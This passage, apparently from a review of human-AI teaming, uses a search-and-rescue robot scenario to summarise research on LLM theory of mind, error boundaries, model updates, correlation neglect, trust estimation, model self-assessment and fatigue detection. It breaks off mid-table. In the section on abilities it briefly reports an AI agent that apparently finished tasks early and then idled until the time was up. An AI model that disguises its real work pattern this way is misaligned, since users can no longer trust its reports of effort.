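Knowing the participants' true mental states also gave the models only limited help in predicting their actions. Chen and colleagues gave the models the participants' own labels and asked what the participant would do next. This was trivial for guides, who could only send messages. For followers, the labels raised GPT-5.5's accuracy at predicting the type of action only from 56 to 58 per cent when the guide could see the drawing, and from 59 to 61 when the guide could not. Llama's accuracy at predicting what the follower would draw rose from 45 to 56 per cent in one condition and fell from 57 to 46 in the other.

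Claude's score rose by one to four points when it was given the true labels, and by three to nine when it wrote out its reasoning without them. With only six test sessions, these small differences could be due to chance. The labels are also very broad. When the searcher started on the rubble in room 3, "executing agreed plan" would have described her reasoning correctly, but a robot that knew this would still not know that she was wrong about where it was.

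Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, tested models on recordings of an exercise similar to the corridor search. A searcher explored an unfamiliar space for coloured boxes while a director elsewhere gave instructions by voice from an incomplete map. Three models (o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma) read transcripts of six dialogues, totalling 1,142 utterances, and after each utterance wrote down what both people believed, wanted and had agreed to do. Human annotators produced one set of records from the transcripts alone and a reference set with the help of video.

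Claude Sonnet 4's records differed from the reference in about 3,400 places, and those of o3-mini and Gemma in about 1,250 each. The human version made from transcripts differed in nearly 1,600. Language models also did the counting, so the lower counts for o3-mini and Gemma are not enough to conclude that they outperformed people. When Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the counts for one dialogue, they found that between 52 and 88 per cent of the reported differences were correct, with the lowest figure for the human version.

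The models recorded between about 450 and 1,500 beliefs and goals that the reference did not support, compared with about 230 for the human annotators. The models' mistakes clustered where speakers referred to places or stumbled over their words, both of which would be common over the radio in a damaged building. A robot that made unsupported inferences like these might assume the searcher had a plan she had never made, and so not ask her about it.

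### Acting on what the model knows

A robot could correctly infer what the searcher believes and still not act on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives an early example in which GPT-4 could explain that two players in a coordination game should take turns, but did not do so when it played. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds that coding agents rarely ask for clarification when instructions are vague, instead going ahead confidently.

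*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language-model agents completed tasks together and, at the end of the same tasks, how well each agent answered questions about what another knew. The agents worked in a simulated house, each with different private information and limits on the messages it could send. Some agents, for example, could not enter certain rooms and had to rely on others. Juneja and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could complete when all of them had all the information, so that failures would mainly reflect how they handled what others did not know.

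On the harder half of the 300 tasks, none of seven leading models completed any task in all three attempts, although they averaged 45 per cent on the questions. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because only the task result required success in all three attempts. On average, GPT-5.4 completed 3 per cent of the hard tasks and passed the questions on 44 per cent. When it had to succeed all three times, it completed none of the tasks and passed the questions on 15 per cent.

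Juneja and colleagues also widened the gap by generating the hard tasks mostly from examples on which models had failed to act correctly. On the standard half, where they relied on such failures slightly less, Gemini-Pro completed 39 per cent of the tasks but passed the questions on only 28 per cent. The size and direction of the gap therefore depend on the tasks, which makes a model's answers about mental states a poor guide to how it will behave in a team.

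Juneja and colleagues traced 93 per cent of a sample of failures to a few kinds of mistake. Agents withheld information a partner needed (as the robot did at door 4), ignored what a partner was unable to do, or used their limited messages badly.

*Agentic Large Language Models* considers three explanations for why a model may appear to understand a teammate's mental state but not act accordingly. The model may lack the ability altogether, it may use the ability only when a situation looks like a test of mental states, or its representations of beliefs may not influence its choice of action. Models coordinate better when prompted to reason about the other player before choosing a move, which is some evidence for the second explanation. If that explanation is right, a designer could help simply by making the model write down what its teammate wants before each action.

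*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to infer a person's goal while the person and a real robot arm built a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each had a picture of how the structure should look from their own side, and neither could see the other's. For each picture the person might have, the model predicted the person's actions and compared them with what the person had done. The robot used the resulting probabilities to plan its moves and talk to the person, and an ordinary program rejected physically impossible moves.

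Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot:

| Version | Average steps | Finished | Average trust score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that infers the person's goal | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Same system without the inference | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

Four of the five students gave up in frustration, so the 10.2 steps are not a completion time. In simulation, two copies of the reinforcement-learning policy finished every time in five steps, so the policy could do the task but not with people. This comparison is weak evidence about inferring goals, however, because the students also worked well with the language model that did not infer them.

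The relevant difference, 5.2 versus 6.4 steps, fits the idea that stating a partner's goal helps, but Mangalindan and colleagues report no significance test, and with five participants the difference could easily be chance. The inference was also fairly easy, since the robot had only four possible pictures to choose from and updated its probabilities just twice per task. The researchers chose GPT-5.4 nano as the language model for its speed and low cost, so a stronger model might do better.

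### Matching the partner's depth of reasoning

Thinking further ahead about a partner can make coordination worse. Suppose the radio has failed, only rooms 5 and 6 are left, and the searcher and the robot both arrive at door 5. They want to split up. What each does depends on how many steps of reasoning about the other they take:

| Depth | Reasoning | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The other is at door 5, so I should take room 6 | Goes to room 6 |
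| 1 | The other will go to room 6, so I should stay | Stays at room 5 |
| 2 | The other expects me to leave and will stay, so I should go | Goes to room 6 |

If both reason at depth 0, they meet again at room 6, and if both reason at depth 1, they both stay. They split up only when their depths differ by exactly one. At depths 0 and 2, they both go to room 6, so the extra reasoning doesn't help.

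In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a game with the same structure. Two agents chose between two options for 15 rounds without communicating, and scored five points whenever they chose differently. When the agents remembered only the previous round, pairs whose theory-of-mind depths differed by one scored the maximum of 75 points, and all other pairs scored zero. In a version of Overcooked, matched pairs took 44 to 51 steps on average, while mismatched pairs took 84 to 100 and often ran out of time.

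Mu and colleagues then built an agent that adapts to its partner. It predicts the partner's next move at each of the three depths, tracks which depth has predicted best, and responds to that depth's prediction. It scored 70 points or more with partners of any fixed depth. Two adaptive agents that always followed their best predictor scored zero together, because each kept adjusting to the other. When the agents chose among the predictors partly at random, they scored 64 to 68.

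Depth mattered less when the task allowed more than one good answer. With three options and more random agents, mismatched pairs averaged 35 to 66 points and matched pairs 47 to 74, so some mismatched pairs outscored some matched ones. All the agents used Llama 3.3 70B in the main experiments, and none of the partners were people. A working radio would also solve the problem at door 5, since either teammate could say which room they were taking.

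### Studies with human partners

A few researchers have tested whether people do better with a language-model agent that reasons about their minds. *DPMT* (2025) describes such an agent for a real-time cooking game. With human partners, it scored higher on all three kitchen maps than a version without the theory-of-mind part. But the players had to follow a fixed strategy, which presumably made them easier to predict than people who can change strategy.

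*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reports an experiment in which people and an agent each made their own decisions in real time in a shared workspace. Each could try to infer what the other was thinking. Teams did worse when both sides could send messages, and most participants thought communicating added to their burden. According to *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025), the agent's theory of mind had no significant effect on team performance.

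The result for messages fits Tambe's rule of weighing the drawbacks of sending a message against the drawbacks of staying silent. In a fast game, reading and writing take time away from the task, and a partner's movements may already show what the partner intends. The searcher and the robot are usually out of each other's sight, so messages are more useful to them.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested whether four techniques that raise models' scores on theory-of-mind tests also make the models more useful in conversation. On mathematics, coding and document editing with simulated users, none of the techniques brought a statistically significant improvement. GPT-4o's overall score on one set of questions went from 83.2 to 83.4 at best, and one version of Llama 3.1 8B became significantly worse at physics.

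The techniques helped more in emotional support, where GPT-4o improved significantly on every measure. But when 100 people compared the models in conversations about problems such as academic pressure, the gains were often too small to notice. Both models are old, and none of the tasks involved a partner doing physical work out of sight. Still, the study is a reason to be cautious about claims that a model that scores higher on tests will be a better teammate.

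The person's own theory of mind may also matter. *Agents of Chaos* cites Riedl and Weidmann (2025) for the view that it plays a crucial role when people work with AI, as it does in human groups. One plausible reason is that someone who considers what the AI does not know will give it better information. If the searcher had radioed that she was in room 3 and that she assumed the robot had moved on to room 5, the robot would not have had to infer her mistake.

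## Knowing what a teammate knows and can do

If the robot reports that room 5 is empty and the searcher thinks somebody is in there, they have to decide whose judgement to follow. That depends on how often each of them is right in rooms like that one, so each needs a model of the other's abilities and of their own.

### The error boundary

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines an AI's *error boundary* as the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. A person working with the AI uses a mental model of this boundary to decide when to accept or override its advice.

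Suppose the robot correctly judges whether a survivor is present in 90 per cent of smoke-free rooms, but in only 60 per cent of smoky ones. The searcher is right in 80 per cent of rooms of either kind, and half the rooms are smoky.

| What the searcher does | Smoke-free rooms | Smoky rooms | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always relies on the robot | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Never relies on the robot | 80% | 80% | 80% |
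| Relies on it only in smoke-free rooms | 90% | 80% | 85% |

If she knew only the robot's average accuracy, she would ignore the robot, because its 75 per cent is worse than her own 80. Knowing the boundary raises her accuracy by five percentage points, to 85 per cent.

Bansal and colleagues used a game about a production line to study how people learn the boundary between what an AI gets right and what it gets wrong. For each object, an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label it defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead press a button that always gave the right answer, but they earned nothing for using it. The game assigned defects at random, so players could not learn to spot defective objects and could learn only which conditions made Marvin fail.

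Players got closer to the best possible choices with practice. For one player, Marvin failed on all small circles. The player first learned to override it on small red circles, then made mistakes on small blue ones, and made most of their wrong decisions before round 45. Players scored higher when the boundary was simple, and generally lower when the objects had more visible features. Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove spam, which may also have removed people who tried but found the boundary hard to learn.

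The robot's limits are harder to learn than Marvin's because the robot is still right in most smoky rooms. If the searcher checks its work in two smoky rooms, there is a 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 chance that she sees no mistake and concludes that smoke doesn't matter. It helps if she can see the conditions the robot faces. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, a 2023 experiment, lowered an AI's accuracy from 100 to 60 per cent and found that people recognised its limits better if they could see the conditions in which it was working.

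### Abilities that resemble no human profile

People can infer much of what a new human colleague can and can't do from what they know of the colleague's other abilities. For example, someone who can build a complicated program can presumably also work on it for an hour and then stop. Such inferences are unreliable about AI teammates.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked AI agents to work on tasks such as programming and research for a set time. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 typically missed the requested time by a factor of 2.9, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by a factor of 1.2. When asked to spend 16 times longer on the same task, Fable worked only 1.9 times longer. Astra's good timekeeping could mislead a user, because in 14 of 158 reviewed runs it appeared to finish early and then waited until the time was up.

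What people hear about an AI also shapes their mental model of it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 participants worked with a language model that the researchers had described accurately, oversold or undersold. Participants' impressions of it then changed according to whether it had met their expectations and how their own confidence had changed, but how well they had done on the task did not predict the change. A searcher who had heard that the robot was "state of the art" might therefore keep too high an opinion of it even after a poor search.

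### When an update moves the boundary

An update that makes an AI more accurate can make its team less accurate if a teammate doesn't know what changed. Suppose a searcher is 80 per cent accurate on her own, and half the rooms are smoky. New software raises her robot's accuracy in smoke from 60 to 95 per cent but lowers it in smoke-free rooms from 90 to 65, so its average rises from 75 to 80 per cent. If nobody tells the searcher, she will go on relying on it only in smoke-free rooms, and the team's accuracy will fall from 85 to (65 + 80) / 2 = 72.5 per cent. If she knew, she would rely on it only in smoke, and the team would reach 87.5 per cent.

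Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with the same game. Marvin started at 80 per cent accuracy, so a player who accepted everything would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85 per cent. Players did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error. When it introduced new kinds, they scored lower than players whose Marvin was never updated, because they had to relearn the boundary.

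Bansal and colleagues measure this by an update's *compatibility*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. If the old robot was right about 75 rooms and the new one is right about 60 of those, the score is 0.8. They trained classifiers to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set made every classifier more accurate, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Penalising new errors during training raised compatibility, and the first gains reduced accuracy very little.

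Language models are updated frequently, and updates can improve or worsen their performance. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of models that grade essays. Updates changed how severely the models graded and, in four of five comparisons, clearly changed a standard measure of agreement. That measure rose between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, then fell by more between 4.5 and 4.6. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no general way to predict which cases an updated model will newly get wrong, so developers cannot easily warn users about them.

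People may adapt when they know a model is new. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and suggests that a new model can make users start exploring again. If the robot's software were updated without notice, the searcher would have no reason to start exploring again.

### Learning from feedback

People can correct their model of an AI if they find out when it was wrong, but most experiments do not tell them. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies from a review by Vaccaro and colleagues. That review had found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants the right answer after each case. The typical study lasted one session, with 30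 cases and no practice.

The re-analysis, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026, compared studies with and without this feedback. The table shows how far the human-AI pair was ahead of (+) or behind (−) its better member, in standard deviations, with 95 per cent credible intervals.

| Studies | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
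| Those in which the AI explained its advice | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can also learn whether the AI is reliable. This is plausible, since a convincing explanation for a wrong answer could mislead somebody who never sees the right one. But the only clearly non-zero result in the table is the harm from explanations without feedback. The most favourable figure rests on 24 measurements. None of the studies compared participants who received feedback with participants who did not, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. A press release about the work, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (idw, 2026), adds that it is unclear how far the findings apply to language models.

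During a real search, the searcher would also get reliable feedback on only some of the robot's reports. If it reports a survivor and she digs, she finds out whether it was right, but if it reports an empty room and they move on, she may never hear about the person it missed. She would learn about its false alarms but not about missed survivors, which are more dangerous, unless they had practised in a building where an instructor knew what was in every room.

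### Advice that repeats what a person already knows

A person who knows exactly how accurate an AI is can still misuse its advice if they do not know what evidence it used. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who adjusts an AI's recommendation in light of a test result without realising that the AI had already used it.

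The searcher could make the same mistake. Suppose she starts with even odds that somebody is in room 5. She hears tapping, which makes a survivor three times as likely as an empty room, but sees no footprints in the dust, which makes an empty room four times as likely. Together these give odds of 3 to 4, or a 43 per cent chance of a survivor. The robot then reports odds of 3 to 1 for a survivor, based only on the same tapping. If she treats this report as new evidence, she counts the tapping twice and switches to thinking a survivor is more likely than not, with odds of 9 to 4, or 69 per cent.

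Economists call this *correlation neglect*. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a study that MIT publicized on 30 November, built a mathematical model of it. The model describes a person who makes a yes-or-no decision with an AI's advice, and it has three main quantities besides the accuracy of each:

- *Overlap* is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.
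- *Awareness* is how far the person allows for this overlap, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).
- *Trust* is the weight the person gives the AI's evidence, where 1 is no discount and 0.5 is half weight.

A person with no awareness simply adds the two bodies of evidence, measured as logarithms of odds:

`total evidence = own evidence + trust × AI's evidence`

Such a person can do worse with the AI than alone, but only if

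`overlap > 1 − trust / 2`

and the AI is weak enough. Here is what the formulas give for somebody who, like the searcher, is right 80 per cent of the time alone, and who has full trust and no awareness.

| Overlap | The person alone does best if the AI's accuracy is | The pair does best if it is | The AI alone does best if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (never) | below 86% | above 86% |
| 90% | below 77% | 77–81% | above 81% |

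At 90 per cent overlap, improving a very weak AI at first makes the pair less accurate, because the person has more evidence to count twice. Giving the AI half weight offers some protection, as it then lowers the person's accuracy only if its own accuracy is below 74 per cent, rather than 77 per cent with full trust. Even with full trust, the pair's accuracy falls only from 80 to 79 per cent at worst, when the AI alone is right about 67 per cent of the time.

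Kong and colleagues then applied the model to data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and answered again. The analysis used 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Accuracy rose from 61.2 per cent when workers answered alone to 82.4 per cent after they saw the AI's advice.

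The main problem was that workers trusted the AI too little, giving its evidence only 0.285 of the weight it deserved. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1 per cent accuracy, although GPT-4o alone would have reached 88.4. Workers with Llama did about as well as Llama alone (79.5 and 78.7 per cent). Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that picked whichever answer, the worker's or the AI's, was more likely to be right. The rule would have raised accuracy with GPT-4o by 2.6 points but lowered it with Llama by 1.4. The drop with Llama was probably because real workers could also read Llama's reasoning and judge it.

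The data do not show that counting evidence twice harmed people. At the workers' level of trust, the model predicts harm only when overlap exceeds 1 − 0.285 / 2 = 0.86, and overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. The data do show that workers had some awareness, but not how much. WebWire's press release, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, opens with the harm from double-counting, which the model predicts. Overlap could be much higher between two teammates listening to the same sounds in a corridor, but nobody has measured it there.

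### Estimating a person's skill

The robot needs a model of the searcher's abilities for the same reason. The framework of Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams represents a capability as a plain statement, such as "she can open jammed doors". But skill is usually a matter of degree, and the robot has to estimate it from a few results.

The Beta distribution is a common tool for estimating a teammate's success rate. It represents how likely each possible rate is and has two parameters, which *TIP* (2023), a model of trust in teams of people and robots, treats as counts of good and bad experiences. Each success adds one to the first count, and each failure adds one to the second. The estimated success rate is the first count divided by the sum of both. If both counts start at 1, every success rate is equally likely at first.

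Suppose the searcher judges five smoky rooms in a training drill and gets the third one wrong.

| After room | Result | Distribution | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 |
| 1 | Right | Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Right | Beta(3, 1) | 0.75 |
| 3 | Wrong | Beta(3, 2) | 0.60 |
| 4 | Right | Beta(4, 2) | 0.67 |
| 5 | Right | Beta(5, 2) | 0.71 |

The distribution also shows how uncertain the estimate is. Its standard deviation is 0.16 after five rooms. After 50 rooms with 40 right answers, the estimate would be 0.79 and the standard deviation 0.06. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) uses the same method to model a person's trust in a robot, and gives successes and failures separate weights so that a failure can count for more than a success.

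The robot can now divide the work. Its own accuracy is 0.60 in smoke and 0.90 elsewhere, so it should leave the smoky rooms to her and judge the others itself. Her true success rate is 0.80, but an estimate of 0.71 leads to the same decision because both are between 0.60 and 0.90.

However, a bad start can make the robot underestimate her skill permanently. If she got only one of the first three rooms right, the estimate would be 2 / 5 = 0.40, and the robot would judge the smoky rooms itself. At her true skill, the chance of a start that bad or worse is about one in ten. Because the robot would no longer see her work in smoke, it would never correct the estimate, and the team's accuracy would stay at 75 per cent when it could be 85. The robot could avoid this by occasionally giving her a smoky room anyway.

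### Artificial trust

*Artificial trust* is an AI's estimate of how far it can rely on a person. It usually covers willingness as well as competence, since a skilled teammate may still not turn up. *Communicating Trust-based Beliefs and Decisions in Human-AI Teams* (Marossi, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, presents a simple version for a simulated search and rescue that uses running scores instead of Beta distributions.

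The robot scores the person's competence and willingness from −1 to 1, separately for searching rooms, clearing obstacles and rescuing victims. Every score starts at 0, and each relevant action raises or lowers it by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. Searching a new room raises both scores, while giving a false location for a critically injured victim lowers both by 0.4. When the person reports that they have searched a room, the robot marks it as searched only if it trusts them. The robot also tracks how consistently its scores change, and trusts the person more often when the changes have been erratic.

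In an experiment with 40 people, a visual summary of these scores increased participants' satisfaction and their trust in the robot. The experiment did not test whether artificial trust led to a better division of work. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) proposes a similar use of trust, in which a team reassigns tasks as its members' performance changes. It bases trust on predictability and integrity as well as capability.

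Such scores can be unfair to the person. Marossi's robot lowers its estimate of willingness when somebody does not answer a request, so it would also mark down a searcher whose radio lost the message. The robot also assumes that people would rather avoid flooded areas, distant tasks and elderly victims, who take longer to carry. Even if this is true of most people, it may not be true of the person the robot is working with.

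The starting values of a Beta distribution can also encode a stereotype. If earlier volunteers had done badly in smoke, a designer might start every volunteer at Beta(2, 8), an estimate of 0.20. The searcher got four of five rooms right in the drill, but that would raise her estimate to only 6 / 15 = 0.40, and the robot would still keep her out of the smoky rooms.

Estimates also go out of date. Suppose she has forced open 18 of 20 jammed doors, giving an estimate of 0.86, and then injures her shoulder and fails at the next three. The estimate from her full record is still 0.76. If the robot counted only her last five attempts, the estimate would be 0.43, which is closer to the truth but much less certain. A single tiring hour could also lower it that far.

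### Whether language models know what they can do

If the robot could reliably tell when it was likely to be wrong, the searcher would not have to learn its error boundary herself. Psychologists call this ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking *metacognition*, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) surveys research on it in language models.

A self-assessment can be good in two ways. It is *calibrated* if the AI succeeds about 80 per cent of the time when it gives itself an 80 per cent chance. It *discriminates* if the AI gives higher chances to the tasks it goes on to complete. Suppose the robot gives itself a 95 per cent chance of being right in smoke-free rooms and 85 per cent in smoke, but is actually right 90 and 60 per cent of the time. If the searcher takes its estimates literally, she will rely on the robot everywhere and be right 75 per cent of the time. But because the robot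 has ranked the rooms correctly, she can still reach 85 per cent if she learns that its "85 per cent" means 60 and relies on it only in smoke-free rooms.

Recent language models have mostly been badly calibrated about their own abilities, but somewhat better at discriminating between tasks they can and can't solve. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to predict whether they would solve short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had models judge finished solutions to 100 harder programming tasks, where each solution was written by an agent running on the same model as the judge. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan,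 Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometry, and then had it try.

| Study | Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

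The last row partly reflects how the researchers chose the problems. The model picked conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50 per cent chance of resolving, which favours those whose difficulty it had underestimated. A mathematician could still use the model's estimates to decide what to try first, because it resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a chance of 75 per cent or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. The estimates could not be used to predict how many conjectures it would resolve.

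Smaller models can be more overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that, on tasks in a computer terminal, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 to 15 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. This matters for robots, which may have to run a small model on board.

Some models get better at choosing which tasks to accept after they experience failure. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model would fail half of them. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to turn down more contracts and earned more, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances of success, so their losses came mainly from overconfidence.

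Asking a model to look for faults also reduces overconfidence. When Kaddour and colleagues told models to find bugs before estimating the chance that a solution was correct, the share of failed solutions that the models rated at 70 per cent or higher fell from 72 to 45 per cent. But the instruction lowered GPT-5.2 Codex's confidence in good and bad solutions about equally. Rescaling that model's original estimates against past results calibrated them better than the instruction did.

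Asking several models for a second opinion may not help much. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, three models predicted whether a solution would succeed before any work had begun. They agreed in 87 per cent of tasks, but only 13 per cent of these shared predictions were right. A person who treated their agreement as three independent opinions would be making the mistake described in Kong and colleagues' model.

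An AI can also record its own results and use them to decide when to hand over work it does badly. *MetaCogAgent* (2026) describes a team of language-model agents that do this, and reports 82.4 per cent accuracy on its own test, 8.7 per cent better than the best alternative way of assigning tasks. But the method assumes that each agent's abilities stay the same. After an update to its vision software, the robot's record of how well it sees in smoke would be as out of date as the searcher's.

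## Detecting a human teammate's fatigue, workload and engagement

A searcher who judges 80 per cent of smoky rooms correctly when rested might manage only 50 per cent when exhausted. The robot is right in 60 per cent of them, so it should leave these rooms to her early in the search and judge them itself once she is exhausted. Fatigue changes her status but not her capability, because rest would restore her accuracy. The robot needs to detect this change to decide who should do the next job. If it only added her late mistakes to its long-run record of her skill, it would react too slowly to her fatigue and would still underestimate her after she had rested.

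*A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) treats changes within one person over time as something a robot must adapt to separately. It counts stress and fatigue among these changes, but also experience and competence, so status and capability overlap somewhat.

Gao and colleagues divide status into cognitive, emotional and physical parts, and fatigue can affect all of them. Workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task takes up, and engagement is how much attention the person gives the task. A searcher who has waited 20 minutes for the robot may be wide awake but no longer paying attention. She needs something to do, whereas an overloaded searcher needs less to do and a tired one needs a rest. Similarly, Hamann (2026) argues in *Windows into the mind* that the automation should take over and land the aircraft if a pilot is completely incapacitated,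 but that in milder cases the pilot may only need assistance.

### From signals to features

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage loop. A system monitors signals from the person and the task, uses them to estimate the person's state, and adapts by taking over or handing back work. The first stage turns raw recordings into features, which are numbers that tend to change with the person's state. Here are some features the robot might use, with other things in the building that could produce the same reading.

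| Signal | Feature | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Eyelids | Share of time the eyes are nearly closed | Dust |
| Gaze | How often she looks from one thing to another | A cluttered room |
| Pupils | Diameter | The brightness of her torch |
| Heart | Rate, and variation in the time between beats | Lifting rubble |
| Brain activity | Strength of fast and slow rhythms | Tense jaw muscles |
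| Response time | Delay before she answers the radio | Both hands on a beam |
| Speech | Speed, pitch and pauses | Shouting over noise |

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A common engagement index divides the strength of the fast beta rhythm by that of the slower alpha and theta rhythms:

`engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)`

If the searcher's readings are 6, 10 and 8, the index is 6 / (10 + 8) = 0.33. If her attention drifts and the readings change to 5, 12 and 13, the index falls to 5 / (12 + 13) = 0.20.

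Even an accurate reading can be ambiguous. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Middleton and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier findings that activity at the front of the brain increases with mental load until a person reaches their limit, and then declines. A low reading could therefore mean that someone has too little to do or far too much, and those situations call for opposite kinds of help. Heart measurements do not always change in proportion to the workload people feel, particularly in highly trained pilots, according to *Perceived workload and heart rate variability in elite military pilots*.

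Combining signals helps because they carry different information. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* (Sekkati, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that signals from the brain, from the eyes, and from the heart and skin each reflect different components of situation awareness. But several ambiguous signals can still all wrongly suggest fatigue. Lifting a beam, for example, would raise the searcher's heart rate, delay her answer and change her voice without tiring her much.

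A single workload score can also leave out information the robot needs. The doctoral dissertation *An adaptive supervisory-based human-robot teaming architecture* estimates cognitive, auditory, visual, speech and physical workload separately. While the searcher moves rubble in silence, her physical workload is high but she can still listen, so a radio call may be fine.

A teammate's speech over the radio could indicate their workload. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025) estimates workload from how people talk. It includes disaster-response exercises in which participants photographed suspicious items that their robot could not see or reach. The participants believed the robot was autonomous, but an experimenter controlled its movements.

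### When two alarms in three are false

Suppose the searcher is fatigued 5 per cent of the time. The robot's detector raises an alarm in 90 per cent of the checks when she is fatigued, and in 10 per cent of the checks when she is not. Over 1,000 checks, this gives:

| | Fatigued | Not fatigued | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32 per cent, are right. The detector rarely misjudges any one check, but most alarms are false because there are 19 times as many checks when she is not fatigued as when she is. If she were fatigued only 1 per cent of the time, 8 per cent of the alarms would be right.

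This can destroy her trust in the detector. If she judges its alarms by their record, using the Beta distribution with starting counts of 1 and 1, then after nine correct alarms out of 28 she will give the next one a 10 / 30 = 0.33 chance of being right. She may start ignoring the alarms, including the true ones (the cry-wolf effect). Yet the detector is right 99.4 per cent of the time when it is silent, so she needs separate levels of trust for its alarms and its silences.

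Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 to 1 per cent would make 83 per cent of alarms correct, if the detector still caught as many real cases. It would usually catch fewer, because raising the alarm threshold also excludes some cases of mild but real fatigue.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if the response takes little time. If carrying on while fatigued would delay the team by 10 minutes, a 32 per cent chance of fatigue means an expected loss of 3.2 minutes, which justifies a one-minute pause but not a five-minute one. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* similarly proposes using the least intrusive response that works. On weak evidence, a system might only keep monitoring or ask the pilot to confirm. With moderate confidence, it could simplify the display or postpone a task. On strong evidence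 of a serious danger, it could recommend handing a task over or take a pre-authorised safety action.

### Following fatigue over time

The robot can do better by combining its checks. A hidden Markov model assumes that the person is always in one of several states, which nobody can observe directly, and moves between them with fixed probabilities. Suppose there are only two states, fatigued and alert, and the robot checks every five minutes. Let p be its current probability that she is fatigued, f the chance that an alert person becomes fatigued before the next check, and r the chance that a fatigued person recovers. The robot first predicts her state at the next check:

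`predicted = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × f`

It then applies Bayes' rule to the detector's output:

`new p = predicted × P(output | fatigued) / [predicted × P(output | fatigued) + (1 − predicted) × P(output | alert)]`

With f = 0.01 and r = 0.19, she is fatigued 5 per cent of the time in the long run, as before. The table shows two alarms in a row, followed by a third check that may or may not raise an alarm.

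| Check | Detector | Predicted | New p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alarm | 0.05 | 0.32 |
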